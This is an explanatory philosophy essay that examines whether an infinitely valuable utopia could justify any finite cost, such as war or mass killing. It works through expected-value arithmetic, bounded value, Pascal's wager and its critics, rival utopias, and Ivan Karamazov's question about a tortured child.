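# Does a utopia of infinite value justify any finite cost?

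## The argument and the ideas it needs

A utopia is an imagined society without the faults of existing ones. Many writers have described utopias that are simply very good places to live, but some people have believed in a perfect society so good, for so long or for so many people, that its total value would have no upper limit. The wars or deaths that might bring about such a society are terrible but limited, and an unlimited good is larger than any limited loss. The troubling conclusion is that any limited loss would seem justified if it brought about the utopia.

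This reasoning appears in several forms in moral philosophy and in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Blaise Pascal used a related argument in the seventeenth century to argue for belief in God, and the reasoning has come up again in recent work on charity and on human extinction. Critics of political utopias have stated it most bluntly. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in a passage reprinted in Schneiderman (2014), held that people who are convinced an ideal society is within reach must think no sacrifice too great for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a line quoted in daughternumberthree (2011), adds the premise that a utopia has infinite moral value because everyone in it is happy forever.

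Few readers will want to accept the conclusion. It is much harder to say which step goes wrong.

### The argument in steps

The simpler version concerns an act that is certain to bring the utopia about, in a world where the utopia would otherwise never come.

1. A utopia that lasts forever has infinite value.
2. Every cost of bringing it about is finite.
3. An act is justified if the good it produces outweighs its cost.
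4. Therefore any act that brings about the utopia is justified, whatever its finite cost.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth, because an infinite value is by definition greater than any finite one. The argument sets no limit on the kind of cost, so a tax, a famine and a massacre all count as finite losses that differ only in size. Line 3 makes this possible because, under it, only the balance of good and bad results matters. Someone who believes in constraints, which are moral rules against doing certain things to a person even when doing so would produce more good, will reject that line.

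No one who plans a perfect society can be certain of achieving it, so the version of the argument that assumes certainty is of little use in real decisions. A second version assumes only some chance of success.

1. A utopia that lasts forever has infinite value.
2. Every cost of trying to bring it about is finite.
3. An act is justified if the expected value of the good it might produce outweighs its cost.
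4. Any chance above zero of an infinite good has infinite expected value.
5. Therefore any act with a chance above zero of bringing about the utopia is justified, whatever its finite cost.

This version is far more demanding, because it applies to any plan with some chance of working, even one that will almost certainly fail. The natural reply to a utopian, that such plans nearly always fail, therefore does not answer it.

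### Credence and expected value

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Someone with a credence of 1 in a claim is certain of it, and someone with a credence of 0 rules it out. People can have credences even when there are no statistics, such as about whether a particular revolution would end in a perfect society.

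Giving that last claim a credence of exactly zero would stop the second version, but few claims about the future of society warrant that certainty. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person multiplies their old credence by a factor that depends on how well the claim fits what they have observed. Zero times any factor is still zero, so a person who starts at zero can never change their mind, whatever they see.

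Expected value combines credences with values. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calculates it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a plan costs 30 units of value and has a one-in-four chance of producing 200 units, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected good is 200 × 0.25, or 50 units, so the plan is worth its cost. When the goods are finite, as they are here, the probability can determine whether a plan is worthwhile. If the chance of success fell to one in ten, the expected good would be 20 units, which is less than the plan costs.

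The size of a probability stops mattering when the good is infinite, because a quarter of an infinite value is infinite, and so is a billionth of it. Beckstead and Thomas use the term "infinity obsession" for theories on which an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite payoff is better than any certain finite payoff. Other writers call this view a form of fanaticism.

An expected value can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if heads comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 unit to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, and so on without end), so the expected value is infinite. Yet the player is certain to win a finite prize, and has a three-in-four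 chance of winning 4 units or less. By the rule of expected value, it would be worth paying any finite fee to play.

### Infinite value and bounded value

A good can be infinite because it never ends or because infinitely many people enjoy it. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) recommends taking most claims of infinite value to mean only that the value exceeds every finite level. The argument about utopia needs only this sense of "infinite".

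Lasting forever does not by itself make a society infinitely valuable. If its first year is worth 1 unit and each later year is worth half as much as the one before, the total never passes 2 units. The total is infinite only if the yearly value doesn't shrink too fast. Whether a society could last forever depends partly on physics. Ord mentions a 1979 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson that a civilization with limited energy might still have infinitely many years of conscious life if it hibernated for longer and longer periods between its active ones.

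Infinite totals are also hard to compare. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, asks whether two units of value at each time are better than one unit at each time, given that both go on forever and add up to infinity. Most people would say yes, but comparing the totals doesn't support that answer. For a similar reason, the size of a finite cost makes no difference to the argument. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that in the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes nothing, so an infinite total stays the same even after subtracting a million deaths. In some other number systems, including the hyperreal numbers that Ord uses, infinite numbers come in different sizes and subtracting a finite cost gives a smaller one. But the result is still infinite, so the utopia is still better than any finite alternative.

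One way to avoid infinite value is to hold that value is bounded, meaning that total value can approach a ceiling but never pass it. For example, a utopia lasting T years might be worth 1,000 × T/(T + 1,000) units. It would be worth 500 units if it lasted 1,000 years, 900 units if it lasted 9,000 years and 999 units if it lasted 999,000 years. Each extra year adds value, but less than the year before, and the total never exceeds 1,000. Such a utopia could not justify a cost of 1,001 units, however long it lasted.

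The idea is almost as old as the coin game. In a 1728 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér argued that a sensible person would value twenty million coins no more than ten million, since ten million would already buy everything they could want. Capping the value of the prizes in this way makes the game's expected value finite.

A ceiling on the value of happy lives is harder to believe in than a ceiling on the value of money. Ord objects that it changes how we must judge ordinary, finite cases, because we could no longer say that one more happy life adds the same amount of good however many others there are. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a matching limit on badness, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. If they are right and goodness still has a ceiling, there is no limit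 to how bad the suffering on the way to a utopia could be, even though the good of the utopia is limited.

### A utopia that might collapse

The argument depends heavily on how long the utopia lasts. Suppose the utopia is worth 1 unit a year, and reaching it has a single cost of C units at the start. If the utopia is certain to last forever, its total value equals the cost after C years and exceeds it from then on. For a cost of a million units, this takes a million years. The utopia eventually outweighs any finite cost, however long that takes, because there is always more time to come.

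Now suppose that in each year the utopia has a 0.1% chance of collapsing for good. The chance that it survives to enjoy a second year is 0.999, a third year 0.999², a fourth 0.999³, and so on. Its expected length in years is therefore

S = 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + …

Multiplying every term by 0.999 gives the same series without its first term. So S − 0.999 × S = 1, and S = 1/0.001 = 1,000. The utopia's expected length is 1,000 years and its expected value is 1,000 units. With this small, steady risk, any cost above 1,000 units is too high, even for a plan that is certain to produce the utopia. For a plan with a one-in-ten chance of success, the limit is 100 units.

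Economists use the same arithmetic when they discount the future, counting each year for a little less than the one before. In the model from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a constant risk of extinction affects the sum exactly as a discount rate would. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, used a discount rate of 0.1% a year and justified it by the possibility of extinction.

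Even if the cost we should accept is finite, it can be very large. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of the world's output every year from 2200 onwards. At the Review's discount rate, removing it would be worth paying 15% of world consumption today, about $7 trillion. Nordhaus finds this absurd and attributes it to the near-zero discount rate. Readers who think future people matter as much as present ones may disagree about the cause, but the calculation shows that a tiny gain can justify a huge sacrifice if it lasts long enough, even when its total value is finite.

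The finite answer also depends on knowing that the yearly risk is 0.1%, and no one could know that about a society that has never existed. Ord shows that the utopia's expected length can be infinite when the risk is constant but unknown. Suppose the risk is equally likely to take any value between zero and some ceiling, say 1% a year. The expected length is then infinite, even though the average risk is 0.5%, five times the risk in the example above.

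To see why, cut the range in half again and again:

- There is a 1/2 chance that the risk lies between 0.5% and 1%. In that case the expected length is at least 100 years, which adds at least 50 years to the overall expectation.
- There is a 1/4 chance that it lies between 0.25% and 0.5%. The expected length is then at least 200 years, which again adds at least 50.
- There is a 1/8 chance that it lies between 0.125% and 0.25%. The expected length is then at least 400 years, which adds at least another 50.

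The halving never stops, and every slice adds at least 50 years to the utopia's expected length, so that length has no limit. This works like the coin game, with years of utopia as the prizes. The utopia will still collapse at some point, because every risk in the range is above zero.

With a known annual risk of 0.1%, the chance that the utopia lasts more than 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk is instead unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%, the chance is about 1 in 100. In the second case, a society that has survived that long is probably one of the very safe ones, so it will probably go on surviving.

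The expected length is infinite only because of the lowest risks in the range. If the risk cannot be lower than one in a million a year, and everything else stays the same, the expected length drops to about 920 years. The whole case for accepting any finite cost therefore depends on risks below one in a million, which hold only a ten-thousandth of the credence. It is hard to be sure of anything about risks that small. This is a problem for the infinite answer, but also for the finite one, which requires certainty that no such risk is possible. Ord notes that the expected length can also be infinite if the risk declines over time, or if one is not absolutely certain that the future is finite.

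The same arithmetic applies to ordinary civilizations. If an imperfect civilization also faces an unknown risk that might be close to zero, its expected length is infinite too, and an act that endangers it no longer has a finite cost. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses this reasoning to argue nearly the reverse of the utopian's case. It treats harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs all possible gains, which are "necessarily finite". The utopian likewise assumes that costs are finite. If both the gain and the harm can last forever, both are infinite, and ordinary arithmetic gives no answer to infinity minus infinity.

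### The steps one can deny

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one of the following:

- The utopia has infinite value, or at least infinite expected value.
- Every cost of reaching it is finite.
- The act has some chance of bringing the utopia about, and a better chance than the alternatives have.
- Expected value is the right guide even when the chance is tiny.
- An act is justified whenever its good outweighs its cost, whatever it does to people on the way.

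## Pascal's wager: an infinite prize at any finite price

Blaise Pascal set out his wager in the *Pensées*, his notes for a book on religion that he never finished. He argued that people who cannot settle whether God exists should still try to believe, because belief is the better bet. The believer may win an eternity of happiness, while, in Pascal's words, "what you stake is finite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called the argument the first well-understood contribution to decision theory.

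Replacing heaven with a utopia in Pascal's wager gives the version of the argument that assumes only some chance of success. But Pascal's gambler gives up their own pleasures for a prize they would enjoy themselves, whereas many of the people who bear the burdens of creating a utopia never see it. The wager is therefore a good test of the arithmetic of infinite prizes, because it leaves aside the question of what we may do to other people.

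### Pascal's argument in three premises

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument from three premises.

1. Rationality requires a credence above zero that God exists.
2. The possible outcomes have the values in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected value, when there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
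|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will. Hájek interprets wagering for God as adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death.

Let p be a person's credence that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is

∞ × p + f₂ × (1 − p) = ∞

and the expected value of wagering against God is

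f₁ × p + f₃ × (1 − p),

which is finite. The result is the same whether p is a half or one in a million, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinity. It is also the same however large the worldly sacrifice in f₂, as long as it is finite. Pascal concluded that "you must give all".

Most critics have attacked the premises. A strict atheist can reject the first by giving God's existence zero credence. Others doubt that a human could enjoy an infinite reward, or that expected value is a good guide to a gamble that one takes only once and will probably lose. Hájek grants all three premises and argues that the conclusion still does not follow.

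### Why every act ties

Suppose that instead of wagering for God you toss a fair coin. If it lands heads you wager for God, and if it lands tails you wager against. Half the time you get the infinite expected value of the wager, and half the time you get something finite:

½ × ∞ + ½ × (f₁ × p + f₃ × (1 − p)) = ∞

So tossing the coin has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. Decision theorists call this plan a mixed strategy because chance decides which basic act you perform. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, also has infinite expected value, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Hájek's most extravagant example is to wager for God only if you see a meteor pass through a mountain by a quantum fluke. The third premise requires the act with the highest expected value "when there is one", but here infinitely many acts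 tie for the highest.

Acts that have nothing to do with the wager also have infinite expected value. A person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a beer might still end up a believer, and so might someone who worships the devil to avoid belief. If p is the probability that God exists and r is the chance that an act ends in lasting belief, the infinite part of the act's expected value is r × p × ∞, which is infinite unless r is zero. Hájek points out that many philosophers think a rational person should give zero credence only to contradictions. This principle supports Pascal's first premise, but it also means that a rational person can't be certain of never becoming a believer, so every possible act has infinite expected value for them.

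The same thing happens with utopia. Suppose a government can choose among three courses:

- A careful plan has a 90% chance of bringing about a utopia of infinite value.
- A reckless plan has a 1% chance and kills a million people.
- If the government does nothing, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the utopia comes about anyway, through the efforts of some later generation.

The reckless plan, the careful plan and doing nothing all have infinite expected value, and a million deaths would not reduce it, so the three options tie. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had already noticed this problem. He compared two acts, one with a 0.99 chance of heaven and the other with a 0.01 chance. Anyone would prefer the better chance, but the standard calculation ranks the acts equally. A utopian could rank either plan above doing nothing only by being certain that no one else would ever build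 the utopia, which is as hard to justify as being certain that the plan would fail.

The tie removes the obligation to make the sacrifice but doesn't rule the sacrifice out. Under the argument about utopia, an act is justified if its expected good outweighs its cost, and the reckless plan still passes that test. But so does every other act, including preventing the plan, so the test gives no reason either to kill a million people or to refrain.

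Doubting that anything could be infinitely valuable does not avoid the problem. Suppose someone gives only a one in a thousand chance that all of Pascal's premises are true. A thousandth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected value for this person too. If they also give some credence to an infinitely bad outcome, they have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Hájek also wrote, calls this "Pascal's Revenge". Because some decisions are obviously better than others, Hájek concludes that either decision theory or this simple way of using infinite values must be wrong.

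### Rolling the die again

In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) defends Pascal by considering a plan to believe in God if a die lands on 1. The plan has infinite expected value before the roll, but loses it if the die lands on another number. Similarly, a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $50 before the draw and is worth nothing once it has lost. After a failed roll, the gambler is an unbeliever facing the original choice. If it was rational to roll the first time, it is rational to roll again, and anyone who keeps rolling will eventually get a 1. Monton therefore thinks it is sensible to skip the rolling and choose belief at once.

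Other philosophers have looked for ways to keep rolling without ending up a believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Robertson, whose gambler rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on through the square numbers. The chance of still being an unbeliever is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two (3/4 × 8/9) and 5/8 after three (2/3 × 15/16). It keeps falling but never drops below a half, so even an endless series of rolls leads to belief only half the time. Easwaran and Monton answered that all these rolls could in principle fit into a moment, after which the gambler would face the same choice again. They proved that a gambler who could roll at every instant of a continuous stretch of time would be certain to end up wagering for God. No one could do this with real dice, but they think we should act as an idealized version of ourselves would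 eventually act.

This reply works against people who leave the decision to dice, but Monton concedes that it doesn't work against everyone. A person might decide to remain an atheist for fifty years and then believe. They may well die first, but the plan has infinite expected value as long as they have some chance of living that long, and it involves no dice roll that could change this in the meantime. Monton also admits that someone who might come to believe without trying already has infinite expected value in their ordinary life; his reply gives such a person no reason to try.

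These exceptions matter more for utopia than the dice do. Governments rarely decide by lot whether to start a revolution, but they often delay, and history often takes an unplanned course. A government that postpones its utopia for fifty years, or never pursues one, still has some chance of seeing it happen. To show that the government should do more, a utopian needs a way to rank some infinite prospects above others.

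### Making the odds count

George Schlesinger, a philosopher of religion, proposed the simplest solution: when several acts have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to win the prize. Wagering for God outright then beats the coin, the die and the beer. The rule also correctly ranks a 90% chance of utopia above a 1% chance.

Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that Pascal never used it, so adding it creates a new, valid argument but leaves Pascal's own argument invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* report a more serious objection from Roy Sorensen, that the rule is ad hoc. There are reasons for maximizing expected value that apply to every kind of choice, but this rule seems to exist only to break an awkward tie.

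The trouble with applying Schlesinger's rule to utopia is that even a tiny increase in the chance of success outweighs any finite loss. If one plan has a 50% chance of success and kills no one, and another has a 50.001% chance and kills a billion people, the rule favours the second. The same notes quote a version by Joshua Golding that makes this explicit: the rational option is the one with the best chance of the infinite prize, whatever finite values are at stake.

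*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) provides the rule's missing foundation. Bartha measures how good one outcome is relative to another, with a third outcome as the zero point, instead of assigning heaven a value of its own. For example, the outcomes might be heaven, a comfortable life on earth, and a poor life as the zero point. Heaven is infinitely good relative to the comfortable life if you would give up the comfortable life for any chance of heaven, however small, with the poor life as the result if you lose. This definition uses only preferences between gambles and no infinite numbers.

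Bartha then measures every outcome in the wager relative to the best one, heaven. Heaven itself scores 1, and every earthly outcome scores 0 because it is negligible by comparison.

| Choice | Score if God exists | Score if there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | 1 | 0 |
| Wagering against God | 0 | 0 |

If the probability that God exists is q, wagering for God has an expected score of q. A mixed strategy that leads to the wager with probability p has an expected score of p × q, which is lower unless p is 1. The two strategies no longer tie, and the calculation is no harder than an ordinary expected value.

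Treating heaven as infinitely good conflicts with continuity, one of the standard axioms of decision theory. Under continuity, if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B for certain. Let A be heaven, B a dollar and C nothing. Someone who thinks heaven is infinitely good prefers any real chance of it to a dollar, so no gamble between heaven and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to them. Bartha therefore has to give up continuity, and with it the usual rule of maximizing expected value. He keeps the other standard axioms and instead maximizes expected value relative to the best outcome.

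Giving up continuity may be acceptable, since it is hard to see how anyone could keep it while believing in infinite goods. A more important consequence of Bartha's definition is that calling heaven infinitely valuable now just means that you would accept any finite loss for any chance of it. Bartha starts from this preference and sets out to show that people who have it can be consistent. He does not try to persuade anyone else to adopt it. A revolutionary who reasons in this way can show that their readiness to sacrifice everything is coherent. But they cannot use the infinite value of utopia to persuade someone who is not already willing to accept any finite loss for it, because by this definition that person does not think utopia is infinitely valuable.

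### Infinite numbers of different sizes

The tie arises because half of infinity is the same as the whole. Hájek therefore tries the surreal numbers, the mathematician John Conway's system, which includes infinite numbers of many sizes. One of them, ω (omega), is greater than every ordinary number. Half of it, ω/2, is also infinite but smaller, and ω/6 is smaller still. If heaven is worth ω, tossing a coin for it is worth about half as much as wagering outright, and rolling a die is worth about a sixth as much. All three are still better than any finite reward.

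The surreal numbers also include infinitesimals, such as 1/ω, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. For a person whose credence in God is 1/ω, the prize has an expected value of ω × 1/ω = 1, which a modest earthly sacrifice can outweigh. The philosopher Graham Oppy has suggested that such a credence might be reasonable. There may be infinitely many incompatible accounts of what God wants, and someone with no reason to favour any of them could spread their credence evenly.

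A critic of utopia could say the same about the endless possible designs for a perfect society. But an infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to raise with evidence as a credence of zero. Evidence that fits a claim a million times better than its rivals multiplies the credence by about a million, and a million times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal, so no ordinary run of evidence could raise it to even one in a billion.

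Ord uses the hyperreal numbers to calculate the value of an endless future from its running total. A utopia worth 1 unit a year has produced 1 unit after one year, 2 after two and 3 after three. Ord treats the whole sequence 1, 2, 3, … as a single infinite number, ω. A utopia worth 2 units a year has the running total 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω. A society that is twice as good every year therefore has twice the total value, although both totals are infinite.

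Probabilities work in the same way, so a chance p of winning a prize worth kω is worth p × k × ω. A 90% chance of the simpler utopia is worth 0.9ω, ninety times as much as a 1% chance, which is worth 0.01ω. Ord presents this as an answer to Hájek's tie, in which a one-in-a-million chance of taking Pascal's wager is as good as taking it outright. Ord objects that the tie also violates a basic principle of decision theory: if one option is at least as good as another however things turn out, and better in some cases, it is the better option. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager does as well as someone who wagers outright if it lands heads and worse, in expectation, if it lands tails, so wagering outright must be better.

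This seems like common sense, but it also gives the argument for utopia its force back. Imagine three courses of action, with a utopia worth ω:

| Course | Chance of utopia | Cost in units | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001ω |
| Peaceful reform | 1% | 1,000 | 0.01ω − 1,000 |
| Violent revolution | 1.1% | 1,000,000,000 | 0.011ω − 1,000,000,000 |

The revolution has a higher expected value than peaceful reform by 0.001ω − 999,999,000, which is infinite because a thousandth of ω is still greater than any finite number. Its expected value would still be higher if it cost a trillion units and improved the chance of utopia by one part in a billion. Under the tie, a utopian could only say that the revolution was no worse than anything else. With Ord's numbers, it is the best of the three courses, and anyone who must maximize expected value has to choose it.

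The value of an act now depends on how much it changes the chance of utopia. An act that lowers the chance is wrong whatever finite good it does, so a revolution that makes utopia slightly less likely is wrong even if it makes everyone alive better off. Delay, however, loses only a finite amount of value. A utopia that begins fifty years late loses its first 50 units and is worth ω − 50. If waiting fifty years would raise the revolution's chance of success from 1.1% to 1.2%, the wait would add 0.001ω to the expected value and subtract less than one unit. Revolutionaries who want to act immediately therefore need a reason to think that waiting would not improve their chances.

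Ord's method also separates utopias that looked equally valuable before. For example, it gives a utopia with a constant but unknown yearly risk of collapse an expected length on the order of the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. Any positive chance of a utopia that lasts forever, even one in a trillion, is therefore better. So a utopian who follows this method should give up a society that is certain to be excellent and will probably last for ages in exchange for a tiny chance of one that can never fall.

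The method has gaps, some of which Ord lists. He has no principled reason for using ω as the unit of infinite value, and the answers to some endless sums depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. The comparisons in the table do not depend on that choice, since each involves a simple multiple of ω. Because the method adds up finite parts, it also can't yet value a good that is infinite all at once. That may be a problem for Pascal, who promised "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", but not for a utopia with a finite value each year.

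Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical about infinite goods. He notes that very large finite goods cause similar trouble, and suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better for a generation to give up a great deal for the sake of every later one, yet permissible for it to refuse. Such limits would help people whom Pascal or a utopian asks to sacrifice themselves, but would do much less for people whom someone else proposes to sacrifice. A rule that allows us to refuse the best act does not forbid anyone, including the revolutionary in the table, to perform it.

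### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek accepts that repairs like these produce valid arguments, but he thinks they all fail as versions of Pascal's wager. Pascal believed that salvation was the best thing possible and that adding to it would make no difference. For this, heaven must have a value that stays the same when we add 1 to it, as ∞ does. But to avoid the tie with the coin toss, its value must get smaller when we multiply it by a half, and ∞ does not. None of the values that Hájek tries meets both conditions:

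- If heaven is worth ∞, nothing could be better, but every act ties and the argument is invalid.
- If heaven is worth ω, the argument is valid, but ω + 1 is better. So is ω², which is infinitely many times as large as ω, and ω³ is infinitely many times as large again.

In the second case, heaven is no longer the best thing possible. It is as negligible compared with ω² as earthly pleasures are compared with heaven.

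Bartha thinks his relative values avoid the dilemma. He only compares heaven with other outcomes, without assigning it a number, so he can say that heaven is at least as good as anything else without placing it on a scale that continues above it. The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe other replies. Michael Rota suggests that salvation could be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Sylvia Wenmackers observes that a larger number on the scale does not prove that a larger reward exists. These replies seem reasonable, and the dilemma's force depends heavily on Pascal's theology.

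A utopian has less need of that theology, because a utopia can justify any finite cost by being better than every finite good, without being the best thing possible. The larger infinities still create a problem, because some of them correspond to societies that are easy to describe. For example, a society that improves forever might be worth 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on. By Ord's method, its total value is ω × (ω + 1)/2, which is infinitely many times the value of a utopia that stays at 1 unit a year. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the improving society is then worth more than a certainty of the steady utopia.

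Anyone who would sacrifice the present for a small chance of utopia should, by the same reasoning, sacrifice that utopia for a small chance of something infinitely better. The citizens of a perfect society would therefore be in as much danger from the argument as we are, and so would the citizens of the society that replaced theirs, if it also had an infinitely better alternative.

Bartha discusses a similar case, in which one god offers an endless life of finite happiness and another offers an endless life of infinite happiness. He thinks it is reasonable to refuse to risk the first for a small chance of the second when losing means an ordinary mortal life. He points out that the gambler in Pascal's wager gives up something finite, whereas this one would give up an endless life. He does not argue for this preference and allows that other people may not share it. A utopian could adopt it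 to protect the utopia once it exists. But the utopian would then be refusing to give up a great good for a tiny chance of an incomparably greater one, which makes it harder to say why people alive today may not do the same.

Hájek also considers giving heaven a very large finite value. He imagines the most sceptical person who gives God any ordinary positive credence, and makes heaven valuable enough that even this person should wager. The coin toss is then worse than the wager, since half of a finite number is less than the whole. But adding 1 to a finite number makes it larger, so heaven is again not the best thing possible. If utopia's value is also finite, it no longer justifies every finite cost. If a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and costs a million units, the utopia must be worth more than 10¹⁵ units to justify it. Doubling the cost doubles the value required. The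 cost that a utopia justifies can still be enormous, but it has a limit, and evidence about the plan's chances and cost can change whether the plan is justified.

### Rival gods and rival utopias

The most familiar objection to the wager is that it supports too many religions. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and J. L. Mackie later added Anabaptists, Mormons, Sunni Muslims and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If each of several gods rewards only their own followers with eternal happiness, Pascal's calculation gives an infinite expected value for following each of them. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more such gods by supposing that, for every number, there is a god who likes contemplating that number above all else.

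According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rival to Pascal's God causes trouble for the wager only if it offers an infinite reward. Otherwise, the gods who do offer one outweigh it. This condition probably rules out Odin. The rewards must also be mutually exclusive, so that no single way of life earns them all. The source of the reward does not have to be a god. It could be a machine that produced endless pleasure, or a utopia.

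Defenders of Pascal reply that the rivals are not equally likely. Jeff Jordan dismisses invented gods because they have no tradition behind them, and Lycan and Schlesinger argue that a perfect God is the simplest hypothesis and therefore the most probable. James Franklin says that Pascal was writing for Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that these readers knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of Greece and Rome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* also denies that Pascal was unaware of other cultures. A defence like Franklin's would be even weaker for a political movement, because its members know about the rival movements they are fighting.

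If the rivals do differ in probability, the methods that make odds count can rank them. In Bartha's version with two gods, the gambler scores q₁ for wagering on the first, q₂ for wagering on the second and 0 for wagering on neither, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each god exists. Wagering on the more likely god is therefore best, however small the difference. Bartha admits that the result depends on each person's credences, and that someone who thought it likely enough that a god rewards atheists should be an atheist.

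Suppose one movement believes that a lasting utopia requires abolishing private property, and another believes that it requires property to be inviolable. Each thinks its society would last forever, and neither society can exist unless the other movement gives way. A neutral observer gives the first utopia a 3% chance of coming about and the second a 4% chance if things continue as they are. If the first movement went to war, its chance would rise to 5% and its rival's would fall to 1%.

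If we use the single value ∞, war and peace have the same expected value. If each utopia is worth ω, peace is worth 0.03ω + 0.04ω = 0.07ω and war is worth 0.05ω + 0.01ω = 0.06ω. War therefore loses 0.01ω, an infinite amount, even before we count the dead. The argument about utopia depends on every cost of reaching it being finite, which is false here because war reduces the chance of another utopia.

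With rival utopias, the calculation therefore no longer justifies everything done to bring one about, as it seemed to with a single utopia. But it could still justify the war. If the observer thought that the war would raise the first movement's chance to 7% instead of 5%, the total would be 8%. The war would then gain 0.01ω and would be worth any number of deaths. A difference of two percentage points in a guess about the distant future decides whether the war is an infinite loss or an infinite gain, and no one can estimate such chances that precisely.

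A plan might also make its own goal less likely. The philosopher Michael Martin imagined a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. In a more plausible political equivalent, a society founded on mass killing may be less able to become just and lasting, because the people who took power by violence are still in charge. Or the attempt might produce a tyranny that lasts forever. If a plan has a 2% chance of an endless utopia and a 3% chance of an endless tyranny that is equally bad, the standard arithmetic gives infinity minus infinity. Ord's arithmetic gives 0.02ω − 0.03ω, or −0.01ω, so the plan is infinitely worse than one that ends in neither.

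Some defenders of the wager look for common ground among the rival gods. If several gods would reward any sincere believer, a person need not know which one exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this generic theism does not solve the problem, and it clearly fails if some gods care about the details. The case for a common core is stronger for utopias, because almost all of them require that civilization survive and remain able to change. Someone unsure which utopia is possible could protect those conditions instead of fighting for one design. But a movement will see no common core to protect if it believes that now is its only chance and that its rivals are about to end that chance forever.

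## Ivan Karamazov's question: one tortured child for a perfect world

Pascal's gambler stakes their own pleasures on a prize they hope to enjoy. In *Rebellion*, a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov considers sacrificing someone else. He asks his younger brother Alyosha, a novice monk, to imagine designing a world in which everyone will be happy in the end. To build it, Alyosha would have to torture one small child to death. Ivan asks whether he would be the architect on that condition, and Alyosha softly says no.

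In Ivan's question, torturing the child is certain to bring about the happy world, so the objection that utopias usually fail does not apply. If the happy world will never come about in any other way, the ties in expected value that undermine Pascal's wager do not arise either. This leaves the simplest version of the argument about utopia, with a single victim as the cost. Anyone who agrees with Alyosha's refusal must deny that the happy world is infinitely good, that the child's suffering is a finite cost, or that an act is justified whenever its good outweighs its cost.

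### Why Ivan refuses

Ivan leads up to the question with stories of cruelty to children that he has collected from newspapers and books. In one, parents lock their five-year-old daughter in a freezing outhouse all night. In another, a retired general has his hounds tear an eight-year-old serf boy to pieces in front of his mother, because the boy had lamed a dog with a stone. Ivan argues against the religious hope that such suffering will prove necessary for an eternal harmony, in which even the mother embraces her son's killer. He does not deny that this harmony will come, and he thinks he might join in the praise if he lived to see it. But he refuses it in advance and, as he puts it, returns his ticket.

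Ivan says that the harmony is not worth the tears of one tortured child. Taken literally, this compares two amounts, so a utopian can answer it by supposing that the harmony lasts longer. But Ivan also says that someone must atone for the child's tears and that no one can. Punishing the torturers would not help, he says, because the child has already suffered. The mother may forgive the killer for her own grief, but she has no right to forgive him for what he did to her son. If Ivan's objection is that no one can compensate the child, a longer harmony does not answer it.

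Alyosha replies that Christ can forgive everyone for everything because he gave his own innocent blood. This may answer Ivan's complaint about forgiveness, but it does not commit Alyosha to building the happy world. Christ gave up his own life, whereas the architect would take the life of a child who has not consented.

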